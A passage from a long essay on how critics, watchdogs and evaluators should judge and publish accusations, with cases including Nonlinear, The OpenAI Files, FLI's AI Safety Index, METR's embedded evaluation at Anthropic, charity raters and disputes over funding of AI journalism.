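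That is what readers should conclude if the critic says only that several people complained. If they learn that exactly two of the 15 complained and the other 13 had nothing serious to report, they should become more confident that the organization is ordinary, because that result is about 12 times as likely at the ordinary organization as at the bad one. Three complaints out of 15 still favor the ordinary organization by about two to one. Four favor the bad one by about three to one, and six by more than 100 to one. A critic who leaves out the people with nothing serious to report can make the evidence appear to support the opposite conclusion without writing anything false.

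This is why the argument over Nonlinear's staff numbers mattered. By Nonlinear's count, 2 of 21 employees complained. With the same assumed rates, and if the other 19 had no serious complaints, that result would be well over 100 times as likely at an ordinary organization as at a bad one. But only two employees lived and traveled with the founders, and both complained. Two complaints out of two are 16 times as likely at a bad organization as at an ordinary one. The right denominator is the number of people who could have had the experience the complaints describe. That number was two for life in the house, but it was larger for an intern deciding whether to work remotely, to whom the interns' experience would have been quite relevant.

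These numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. Two people who share a house and talk to each other are not independent witnesses. Nobody knows how common serious complaints are at ordinary AI safety nonprofits, and an employee who doesn't complain may be afraid. The calculation also treats all serious complaints as equal, but if bank records show that a director took a donor's money, it hardly matters how many colleagues were happy.

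One forum user tried the exercise Pace had recommended, writing down expectations before reading the post. The user assumed the organization had 25 employees and had been active for five years, and tried to allow for a hostile reporter and a vengeful former employee. Leaving aside personal trust in Pace, the user found the evidence somewhat weaker than expected and the allegations worse, and overall thought less of Nonlinear. Pace pointed out that Nonlinear was much smaller than the user had assumed. Writing down expectations first seems a sensible way to read a one-sided post, but readers can do it properly only if the critic says how many people worked at the organization, how many the critic approached, and what the others reported.

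### What another week is worth

A critic can use the same model to judge when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a critic is 70% confident of a damaging claim, and that if the claim is false, there is an even chance that a reply within a week would show it. Waiting then prevents a false publication with probability 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so on average it avoids 0.15H. If no such evidence arrives within the week, the critic's confidence rises to about 82%.

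The loss from waiting depends on how soon the warning would have helped anyone. If the benefit of a true claim is spread evenly over a year, a week's delay loses about a fiftieth of B. With a 30% chance that the claim is false, the expected loss is about 0.013B. For a critic who considers H and B equal, the expected gain from waiting is about 11 times that loss. Even if H is a third of B, as a 25% threshold implies, the gain is 0.05B, almost four times the loss. So accepting a low threshold does not by itself justify refusing to wait a week.

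The critic's time, the risk to sources and the danger of being talked out of a true claim could still justify not waiting. Habryka raised this last danger when he defended Lightcone's refusal. He had heard of people who meant to warn others about Bankman-Fried but talked to him first and came away reassured, without a real answer to their concerns. If there is a 10% chance of this happening to a critic whose claim is true, waiting loses a further 0.07B. That more than cancels the gain from waiting for the critic with the 25% threshold, but the critic who considers H and B equal still gains roughly 0.07B.

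A critic can reduce this danger by asking for documents instead of another conversation, and by having somebody who was not on the call read them. Nonlinear's founders had offered documents, so a reply probably had a better than even chance of exposing an error in claims about contracts and payments. For a claim about a private conversation that left no record, the chance may have been close to zero.

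Waiting a second week usually helps much less. After the first, the chance that the claim is false has fallen to about 18%. If the subject has had time to send evidence but hasn't, the chance that another week will produce any may be only one in ten. Waiting again then saves less than 0.02H. Critics can therefore justify granting one extension and refusing the next. If someone is about to accept a job or send money, the critic can warn that person privately and keep the later publication date.

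### Wording, private details and remedies

Pace predicted that if Nonlinear hired more people in the community, it would be "more-likely-than-not to chew up and spit out" other young idealists. The probability is modest, but readers are much more likely to remember the verbs. Habryka had said the post aimed to publish evidence and let people refute it, not to judge. *Effective Aspersions* cites Pace's prediction as evidence that the post did judge. Pace's reference to "illegal drugs" showed that vague words can have the same effect as lurid ones.

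Plain facts are usually safer than a description of someone's character. Nonlinear reports that Alice accused the founders of being financially controlling. It answers that they were the opposite, since she had almost complete control over a budget of about $240,000 and chose her own pay. Pace reported that the money for her project was to stay in Nonlinear's bank account and that she would have to ask for it. Both accounts could be true. Readers would learn more from a statement of what Alice could spend without asking than from an argument over the word "controlling".

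The critic should also be exact about who did what. Pace originally wrote that both founders and Spartz's brother had intimidated the employees. When a reader questioned this, Pace said he had reports of intimidating actions by the two founders only, and the sentence now names just them. He also agreed that the post had not made clear enough that the central allegations were not about the brother. Using phrases like "the leadership" or "the team" can also implicate people the evidence does not cover, particularly at an organization with only three or four senior people.

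Private details need a separate test, because a true detail may still not belong in a critique. If removing a detail wouldn't change what a reader ought to do, the critic should probably remove it. A sexual relationship between a manager and an employee is relevant to people thinking of working for that manager, but the manager's earlier relationships are not. A diagnosis is rarely relevant. Pace's post and Nonlinear's reply both contained more about people's private lives than a job applicant needed.

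TracingWoodgrains gives a better example from the same community. In 2022 a panel investigated complaints against the organizer of a meetup. In its report, the panel discussed several specific allegations, said it could not substantiate any others, and left those out at the organizer's request. Readers still learned that other allegations existed, which leaves some suspicion, as Wegner's results would suggest. But the organizer did not have to answer a published list of claims that nobody could confirm. The drawback is that people with similar experiences may not come forward if they never learn what others alleged. The panel could have addressed this by inviting further reports without describing the earlier ones.

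The critic's recommendation also affects the threshold, because some remedies would do little harm to an innocent subject. In the Nonlinear post, Pace advised people who worked with the founders to sign proper employment contracts and keep written records. He also recommended excluding the founders from professional communities that don't want people silenced about bad experiences at work. Contracts and records would be harmless even if every accusation were false, but exclusion could end a career. The ratios below are illustrative, but they show how much the required confidence can vary for the same accusation.

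| What the critic urges | Harm if the claim is false | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Get pay and duties in writing | A tenth of the benefit if true | 9% |
| Speak to former staff before accepting a job | A third of the benefit | 25% |
| Do not work there | Equal to the benefit | 50% |
| Exclude the leaders from events and funding | Nine times the benefit | 90% |

Both sides are partly right. A 25% suspicion can justify advising applicants to speak to former staff if the critic can do so without publishing the accusation, but it can't justify publishing the accusation in the expectation that readers will do no more than talk to former staff.

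Pace wrote that he thought it "quite plausible (>20%)" that Nonlinear would spend a project's grant money on something else. This was an impression, and he gave no example of a misspent grant. His suggestion that earlier funders ask for receipts would have been just as useful without the percentage, and would have done the founders much less harm if his impression was wrong.

### A five-person nonprofit and a large company

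At a nonprofit with five staff, an accusation against "management" identifies one or two people. If two employees spend a month answering it, the organization loses 40% of that month's work, while a company with several thousand employees can leave the answer to its press office. A large company's chief executive has also sought influence and can reach more readers than almost any critic. The company's decisions affect far more people, so a true claim about them is more valuable. Because the benefit of criticism is larger and the harm is smaller relative to it, the threshold for criticizing the company's conduct should be lower. This doesn't extend to its junior staff, because an engineer named in a post about the company is as exposed as anyone at the nonprofit, and the press office may not defend them.

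A few complaints from former employees are weaker evidence against a large company than against a small nonprofit. If 5,000 people have worked at a company and 10% have serious complaints, that is 500 people, and a persistent critic will find a dozen of them whether the company is ordinary or terrible. Finding a dozen is therefore weak evidence about how common such complaints are. At a nonprofit with six former employees, complaints from four of them are strong evidence that such complaints are common.

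A critic of a large company does better with evidence that applies to all staff, such as a written policy or a standard contract. For example, critics could judge the limits on criticism that OpenAI's exit agreements used to contain by reading the terms, without asking how many departing staff felt mistreated. A very small nonprofit may have no written policy, so the critic may have to speak to nearly everyone who has worked there, which would take about a week of phone calls for six former employees.

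## Watchdog reports, scorecards and embedded evaluators

A volunteer can phone six former employees of a nonprofit, but tracking a company with thousands of staff through years of promises and policy changes is closer to a full-time job. A few permanent organizations now do this work. Some compile what others have published or grade companies against a list of practices, and since 2026 some evaluators have also worked inside the companies. Unlike most forum critics, these organizations expect to publish about the same subjects again, so a flaw in their methods will recur in later reports.

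### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published The OpenAI Files, a website that collects criticisms of OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. The Midas Project monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises, and the Tech Oversight Project campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies. They called the site the "most comprehensive collection to date of documented concerns" about OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was trying to change its legal structure at the time, and the two watchdogs wanted lawmakers and regulators to pay attention.

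Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the evidence came from more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Much of it had already appeared in lawsuits, news reports and open letters, so reporters, editors and lawyers had done most of the checking. The compilers mainly had to select the material and copy it accurately. Readers can follow links to the original sources, which they could not do with Omega's confidential ones.

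The release's 200 sources may not all be independent, since several may report the same leaked memo, and a compilation of concerns leaves out former employees who had none. Its strongest item is probably the charge that OpenAI used restrictive agreements and threats to vested equity to silence departing staff, which readers can check against the agreements.

The watchdogs were less consistent about separating fact from inference. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, described the work as "an archival project" in The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025), and said readers should draw their own conclusions. But the press release includes conclusions. In it, the head of the Tech Oversight Project makes personal accusations against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and says that Altman "refused to invest in product safety". That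 last claim is too strong. In a survey answer that the Future of Life Institute (2025) printed a month later, OpenAI listed British and American government institutes and three independent labs that had tested its o3 model. This testing may have been inadequate, but it was an investment in safety that OpenAI made under Altman. The release elsewhere refers to "multiple failures to live up to past safety commitments", which readers can check by comparing each commitment with what OpenAI did.

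The release also warned that the restructuring could transfer control from the nonprofit's board to a for-profit corporation. It did not mention that OpenAI had announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The watchdogs had grounds to doubt how much control the nonprofit would really have, but a reader of the release would not have known there was a dispute. A compiler can include a subject's published position without contacting anyone.

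It is unclear whether the watchdogs asked OpenAI for a response before publication, and their press release doesn't mention doing so. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge, but that request was about the finished report. OpenAI had already had a chance to answer most of the original stories, which arguably makes contact less important for a compilation, but it had not had a chance to answer the pattern the watchdogs built from them. A letter listing the ten or so central claims would have given it that chance, and would have taken very little time compared with collecting 200 sources.

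Compilations also need corrections because an entry can become wrong after publication, when a newspaper corrects the article behind it or a court rejects the complaint. The press release has no instructions for reporting an error. A dated log of changes, with the date each source was last checked, would deal with both problems.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes grades for leading AI companies twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covered nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether outsiders test a model before its release and whether staff can safely report problems.

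FLI's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, mostly from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey on April 20. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that five companies answered it and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets and sent them to seven outside reviewers, most of them academics. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade mostly on outside testing and another on bug bounties. FLI then averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

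OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment, the average of the reviewers' grades, illustrates the kind of evidence they used. Two of them thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of risks. But OpenAI had disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which left that period largely unexamined. Like the other companies, it also had not run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

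On the American scale that FLI uses, a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B- is worth 2.7. FLI's results table gives only letter grades for the domains, but each letter implies a range of scores.

| Domain | OpenAI's grade | Implied score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 to just under 2.7 |
| Current harms | C | 2.0 to just under 2.3 |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | 2.3 to just under 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 to just under 1.7 |
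| Governance and accountability | C | 2.0 to just under 2.3 |
| Information sharing | B- | 2.7 to just under 3.0 |

These ranges put OpenAI's overall average between 2.10 and 2.45, and FLI's published figure is 2.28. FLI's table converts this to a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the text beside the table gives OpenAI a C+. The table must be right if FLI applied the same rule to every company. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ and xAI's 0.65 an F, although both are closer to the next grade up, so FLI evidently rounds down. By that rule 2.28 is a C, and the small error in the text hides the drop in OpenAI's grade from anyone who relies on it.

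The letter grade also depends heavily on individual reviewers. If four people graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, the domain score would have risen by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, enough to turn the C into a C+. Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI is much more secure. Readers cannot test these effects precisely, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. FLI names the reviewers but does not say which of them made a remark such as "entirely inadequate", so nobody can ask that reviewer to defend it.

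FLI acknowledges more serious limits. It cannot verify what the companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish companies with poor practices from those that merely disclose little. Mistral's F for risk assessment means that reviewers found almost nothing to assess, which is a fair complaint about transparency but weak evidence of what Mistral does in private. On whistleblowing, some reviewers thought there was too little to evaluate at several companies, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs, and describes them as more useful for comparing companies' governance.

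Two of the indicators also reward companies for cooperating with FLI. One is whether a company completed FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by FLI, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. A careful company might reasonably refuse to sign. These are only two of the ten indicators in one domain, so they probably changed the scores very little, but a scorecard is more convincing when a company can earn full marks without supporting the grader's campaigns.

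FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates those frameworks, and used some of the evidence SaferAI had collected. FLI's own reviewers did the scoring, but if both organizations rate a company's framework poorly, their judgments are not fully independent.

Companies can comment mainly through the survey, which they complete before the grading. FLI's published method includes no step at which a company sees its evidence sheet or provisional grades. The survey doesn't give companies a right of reply, because they answer general questions without knowing what the reviewers will hold against them. For instance, FLI's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and Meta would not learn from a questionnaire about reporting channels to expect that criticism. FLI could easily fix this by sending each company its own sheet a week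 before the reviewers get it and printing any answer beside the evidence. It would not need to share the grades, and doing so would invite lobbying.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees got equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It said it would instead show the information to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and what evidence they could.

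Anthropic gave up any right to stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reported that these include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may tell readers about the redactions and whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

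OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The power to redact or delay a report differs from the right of reply that newsrooms give, although both let the subject see what is coming and influence the text. When a newsroom prints a reply, readers can weigh the allegation against the answer, but a redaction removes information that the subject has chosen to withhold. Newsrooms also set the deadline for a reply, whereas a company that asks for a delay is trying to move the publication date. Nonlinear's founders asked for a delay too, and Lightcone could refuse because it needed nothing further from them.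 An assessor who hopes to be working inside the company next year would find it harder to refuse, even if the agreement says the company may only ask.

A delay can also defeat the purpose of a report. If an assessor finds a serious flaw a week before a model's release and waits a month to publish, customers learn of it three weeks after they start using the model. There are good reasons to wait, such as a security hole the company has not yet fixed. Readers could judge whether a delay was justified if each report stated when the assessor finished it, how long publication was delayed and why.

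METR had already been examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its findings on November 5. Its staff spent just over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. Lightcone spent roughly the same number of hours investigating a nonprofit run from a shared house.

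METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. News coverage left out much of that caution. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

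METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to avoid revealing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

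METR also stated that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. That right is far broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. The work began in August, so an older agreement may have governed it. Readers should check which terms apply to a particular report before relying on a company's general description of them.

Redactions matter more when experts could interpret the hidden evidence in different ways, and METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can dispute METR's benchmark analysis, which it published with a range of alternative results, but they cannot propose a better reading of documents they have never seen. In late November the chair of a committee of Britain's House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the full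 report or the missing information. The company accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that it was still assessing (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic also said that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

Some of METR's other work suggests that evaluators with inside access can still disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that, for an earlier risk report from February 2026, METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions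 and saw five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic then planned changes to its report. METR published both its original and updated reviews and explained the differences, which few forum critics do. This lets readers see how far a subject's response changed the verdict.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking regulators, who station examiners inside the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before the terms appeared. Gyges argued that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot opt out of supervision. METR also had only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. These points are sound, though they don't establish the bad faith that the post goes on to allege. The comparison also fails because bank examiners normally keep their findings secret and rely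 on a regulator that can order a bank to change. METR can't order anything, so publication is nearly all the power it has, and a redaction weakens it more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued more broadly that AI safety cannot yet develop standards from opaque judgments, because other researchers need the evidence in order to improve on them. Auditing works when there are settled claims to audit. Cotra considered an outside evaluator's verdict on AI risk to be one more opinion, because AI companies do not make standardized statements about risk and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

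This seems right about the long run, but the current reports still have some use. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's account of its own acceleration. A reasonable next step would be for another evaluator to read the unredacted report under the same confidentiality terms and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would give readers a second judgment without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

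### What charity raters do

Charity raters have dealt with many of these problems for longer. They also publish judgments that can affect donations, often about organizations too small to defend themselves easily.

Charity Navigator, an American rater, gives charities up to four stars, based mostly on tax filings and other standard data. When it learns of serious allegations, usually from news reports or government action, it can add an advisory to the charity's page, graded by level of concern. At the highest level, it withholds the star rating. It says it takes no position on the allegations and does not try to verify them. The OpenAI Files uses quite a similar method, but each Charity Navigator advisory concerns a particular matter, which gives the charity something definite to resolve.

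In March 2015, for example, Charity Navigator put the Clinton Foundation on the watch list that preceded the current system, after news reports about the foundation's foreign donors and tax filings. It removed the foundation that December, after the foundation published amended tax forms and a memo explaining them. The foundation knew what it had to produce, but the listing was based on other people's reporting and lasted nine months. A disclaimer about taking no position probably does little to stop readers from inferring guilt.

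GiveWell, which recommends a small number of charities after detailed research, works more like an embedded evaluator. It asks a charity for internal data, writes a review and shows the charity a draft before publishing. The charity can correct mistakes and object to the release of confidential material, but GiveWell decides on the conclusions. This process catches errors that no outsider would notice, but it depends on the charity's cooperation, and a charity that expects a bad review has little reason to cooperate. Charity Navigator can assess an unwilling charity from its tax filings, and FLI can similarly grade companies that ignore its survey.

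In 2017 GuideStar, a database of nonprofits' tax filings and other records, noted on the profiles of 46 organizations that the Southern Poverty Law Center had classified them as hate groups. Conservative leaders protested that a neutral source of data was repeating a contested political judgment. By late June GuideStar had removed the notices, citing its commitment to objectivity and threats against its staff, and offered to supply the information on request. One of the listed organizations, Liberty Counsel, sued anyway, and a federal judge dismissed the case in January 2018.

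The threats make it hard to know how GuideStar would have responded to the criticism alone. The design was weak either way. A short label gave donors no information about what an organization had said or done, and GuideStar could not easily defend 46 judgments that its own staff had not made. A listed organization could not get its classification corrected through GuideStar, since only the SPLC could change it. The SPLC could also be wrong, and in 2018 it apologized and paid $3.375 million for wrongly listing a British campaigner against extremism among anti-Muslim extremists in a different publication.

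A watchdog that uses another body's rating should link to the evidence behind it, check the most damaging entries itself and accept challenges directly. FLI did some of this when it used SaferAI's material but had its own reviewers do the scoring. FLI also recommends steps that would improve a company's grade, such as publishing a safety framework, and the company can expect a new grade in about six months.

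## Critics' funding and conflicts of interest

The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies, also helps pay for journalism about them. Its *Tarbell* (2025) lists a $150,000 grant to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports reporters who cover AI. That autumn, the connection caused a dispute between OpenAI and NBC News, in which OpenAI complained about who had paid for a story but not about its accuracy.

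### What a critic should tell readers

Critics should disclose anything that gives them a reason to want the subject to look bad, or a competitor to look good. This includes their funding, jobs, rivalries, close friendships with sources, and payments to or from sources, such as Pace's payments to Alice and Chloe.

A list of funders is often not much help in AI safety, because a few funders support so many of the groups. Readers need to know how a critic's funder is connected to the organization being criticized. "Last year our main funder turned down the organization we are criticizing" is much more informative than "Coefficient Giving funds us." Anonymous critics such as Omega can rarely disclose this much without identifying themselves.

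Suppose a critic says that a company misled regulators. If the critic has no stake in the matter, the accusation might raise a reader's probability that it is true from 10% to about 36%, as the former employee's report did in the earlier example. A critic funded by a competitor has a motive to make the accusation even if it is false, so they might be only twice as likely to make it if it is true. In that case, the probability should rise only to about 18%. If the critic publishes the misleading letter itself, the reader can judge it directly, and the critic's funding matters mainly as a clue to what the critic may have left out.

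Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. Critics who disclose a conflict therefore still have to check their claims as carefully as before.

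### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several small nonprofits that had criticized it. NBC News later counted at least seven, according to Futurism. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its court fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival company and accuses OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

OpenAI sent one subpoena to Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, and another to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode supported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said this covered his communications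 with state lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees.

According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project and its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston. Johnston said OpenAI wanted every text, email and document relating to its governance and investors, in the "broadest sense permitted". He said this meant, in practice, identifying everyone the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring, including reporters, congressional offices and former employees.

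OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, noted that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information in litigation and posted an excerpt that he said showed every document request. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, wanted to find out whether the groups' backers held stakes in competitors "worth billions of dollars".

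Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode told OpenAI that it was not funded by Musk and would not hand over anything, and as of October 10 it had not heard back. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money with a simple "man I wish". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

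OpenAI had some reason to ask about Encode. The group had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and a court might reasonably want to know whether he had paid for it. Messages between Encode and Musk, or a list of donors, would have helped answer that. Calvin's messages to students about a state bill seem much less likely to have helped. The demand on the Midas Project could also have exposed former employees who had talked to the group in confidence, and for many sources exposure is the main danger in talking to a critic.

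OpenAI's search for Musk's money produced at least one false lead. OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk because the chair of CANI, another group it pursued, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who owned the house told the San Francisco Standard that their street had once been called Tesla Street.

Critics can weaken suspicions about their funding by naming their funders before anyone asks, but this offers limited protection. The OpenAI Files said that no competitor of OpenAI had funded it, and the Midas Project still received subpoenas two months later.

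### The NBC story and the Tarbell fellowship

NBC News reported on the subpoenas in October 2025. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center, which pays mostly early-career journalists to work in established newsrooms for several months. OpenAI privately complained to NBC that Tarbell's funders included the Future of Life Institute, which the story named as one of OpenAI's targets. NBC then added a disclosure. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article for the news site Semafor, says NBC did so "quietly".

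The financial link was real but indirect. The institute's grant supported Tarbell Grants, a program for established journalists reporting on harms from AI, which is separate from the fellowship. But money for one program can free up money for another, and editors can't expect readers to know the programs are separate. NBC should have included the disclosure from the start. OpenAI's complaint was right about this, but it had no bearing on whether the subpoenas existed. The San Francisco Standard had described them a month earlier, and Fortune also covered them. Semafor lists neither among the newsrooms that host Tarbell fellows.

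Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that the center keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work. He said it never directs assignments or angles, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Semafor that fellows work under each newsroom's editors. Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest funder, said it was not involved in coverage decisions. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

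This kind of firewall keeps donors away from individual stories but doesn't cover the choice of fellows. Downes, who writes about education and media, argued that Tarbell had already exercised its influence by selecting them. Tarbell accepts few applicants. *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (sawyer, 2025) describes a staff job that involved vetting more than 2,000 applications, and the 2025 class had 16 fellows. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. But people who already think AI is dangerous are probably more likely to apply, so the fellows could lean that way even if Tarbell ignored their opinions.

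Tani thought fellows had produced real scoops, some favorable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Even so, he advised editors to "think twice" about taking reporters paid by a group with an ideological point of view when trust in the media is so low. He disclosed that Semafor had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and had ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A media ethics expert he approached declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

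Refusing such reporters would also have drawbacks. In its pitch to donors on Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Tarbell argues that most newsrooms cannot afford long investigations of AI companies. Donors fund reporters in other fields on similar terms. Under Report for the World's *Funding Guidelines*, the newsrooms that host its reporters keep full editorial control, and donors have no influence over what they publish.

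The usual safeguard is to name the donors. The *Policies* of The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom, combine a firewall with naming anyone who gives $5,000 or more. Jessica Huseman, an editor at the nonprofit Votebeat, told the Columbia Journalism Review that naming donors also helps a newsroom's own staff, because reporters who see an out-of-character article can check whether an interested donor has just given a large sum. Tarbell's publication, Transformer, says in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. A page like that is enough for general coverage, but an article that mentions a funder should also disclose the funding.

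### Exposés of AI safety funding

The Tarbell dispute was part of a wider political argument. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Several outlets have since traced the funding of AI safety groups, but they have generally documented who paid whom much better than what effect the money had.

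The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, from late 2025, named four of Tarbell's donors and described their ties to effective altruism. It put the contributions from the Future of Life Institute and another fund at between $100,000 and $1 million each. The Examiner asked Tarbell for comment and quoted Crosson's answer fairly, but printed nothing from the donors, the fellows or their editors.

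The headline's claim that the donors were "shaping coverage" has much weaker support. The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, but it did not compare those articles with other reporters' work. If 70% of the fellows' stories concerned harms from AI and the figure for their colleagues on the same beat was 65%, the funding would explain very little. AI reporters elsewhere also cover many of the topics it listed, such as deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centers. The Examiner itself offered another explanation, that negative headlines attract more readers.

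Its detail about staffing supports a better argument. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. When newsrooms are shrinking, a donor who pays for AI reporters can increase the amount of AI coverage without influencing what they write. This seems likely, and it doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith.

In September 2026 the same newspaper published another exposé, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026). The word "allies" in the headline is vague: it could mean investors, former colleagues, or people who merely agree with Anthropic about regulation, and each would give readers a different reason for doubt. The quotation marks around "independent" imply that the groups are not independent, but a shared donor is not enough to establish that.

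The Dossier's newsletter article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* went further and suggested a motive. It described Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, as a major shareholder in Anthropic, and said Anthropic wants regulation that would shut out competitors. A stake in Anthropic is a real conflict of interest, and readers should know about it. But Moskovitz also signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and someone who believed that would probably fund the same groups without owning any shares. The evidence for a commercial motive would be better if the people he funds treated Anthropic favorably, and the fellows' critical stories about the company count somewhat against such a motive.

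The broadest argument is in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship. It says that AI companies, evaluators, donors and subsidized journalists reinforce one another, so that alarming findings create demand for more evaluators, and it compares them to the researchers who studied disinformation on social media. Its opening summary objects to METR because Anthropic favors it as an evaluator, because METR's chief executive holds an unusual opinion on immigration, and because METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. The summary includes no response from METR.

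METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is a fair worry, but readers can assess it directly from the access terms and the redactions. The other objections have little to do with whether METR's findings are reliable. The federal money goes to RAND, and a collaboration with RAND doesn't give the government control of METR. A view on immigration has no obvious bearing on measurements of AI models.

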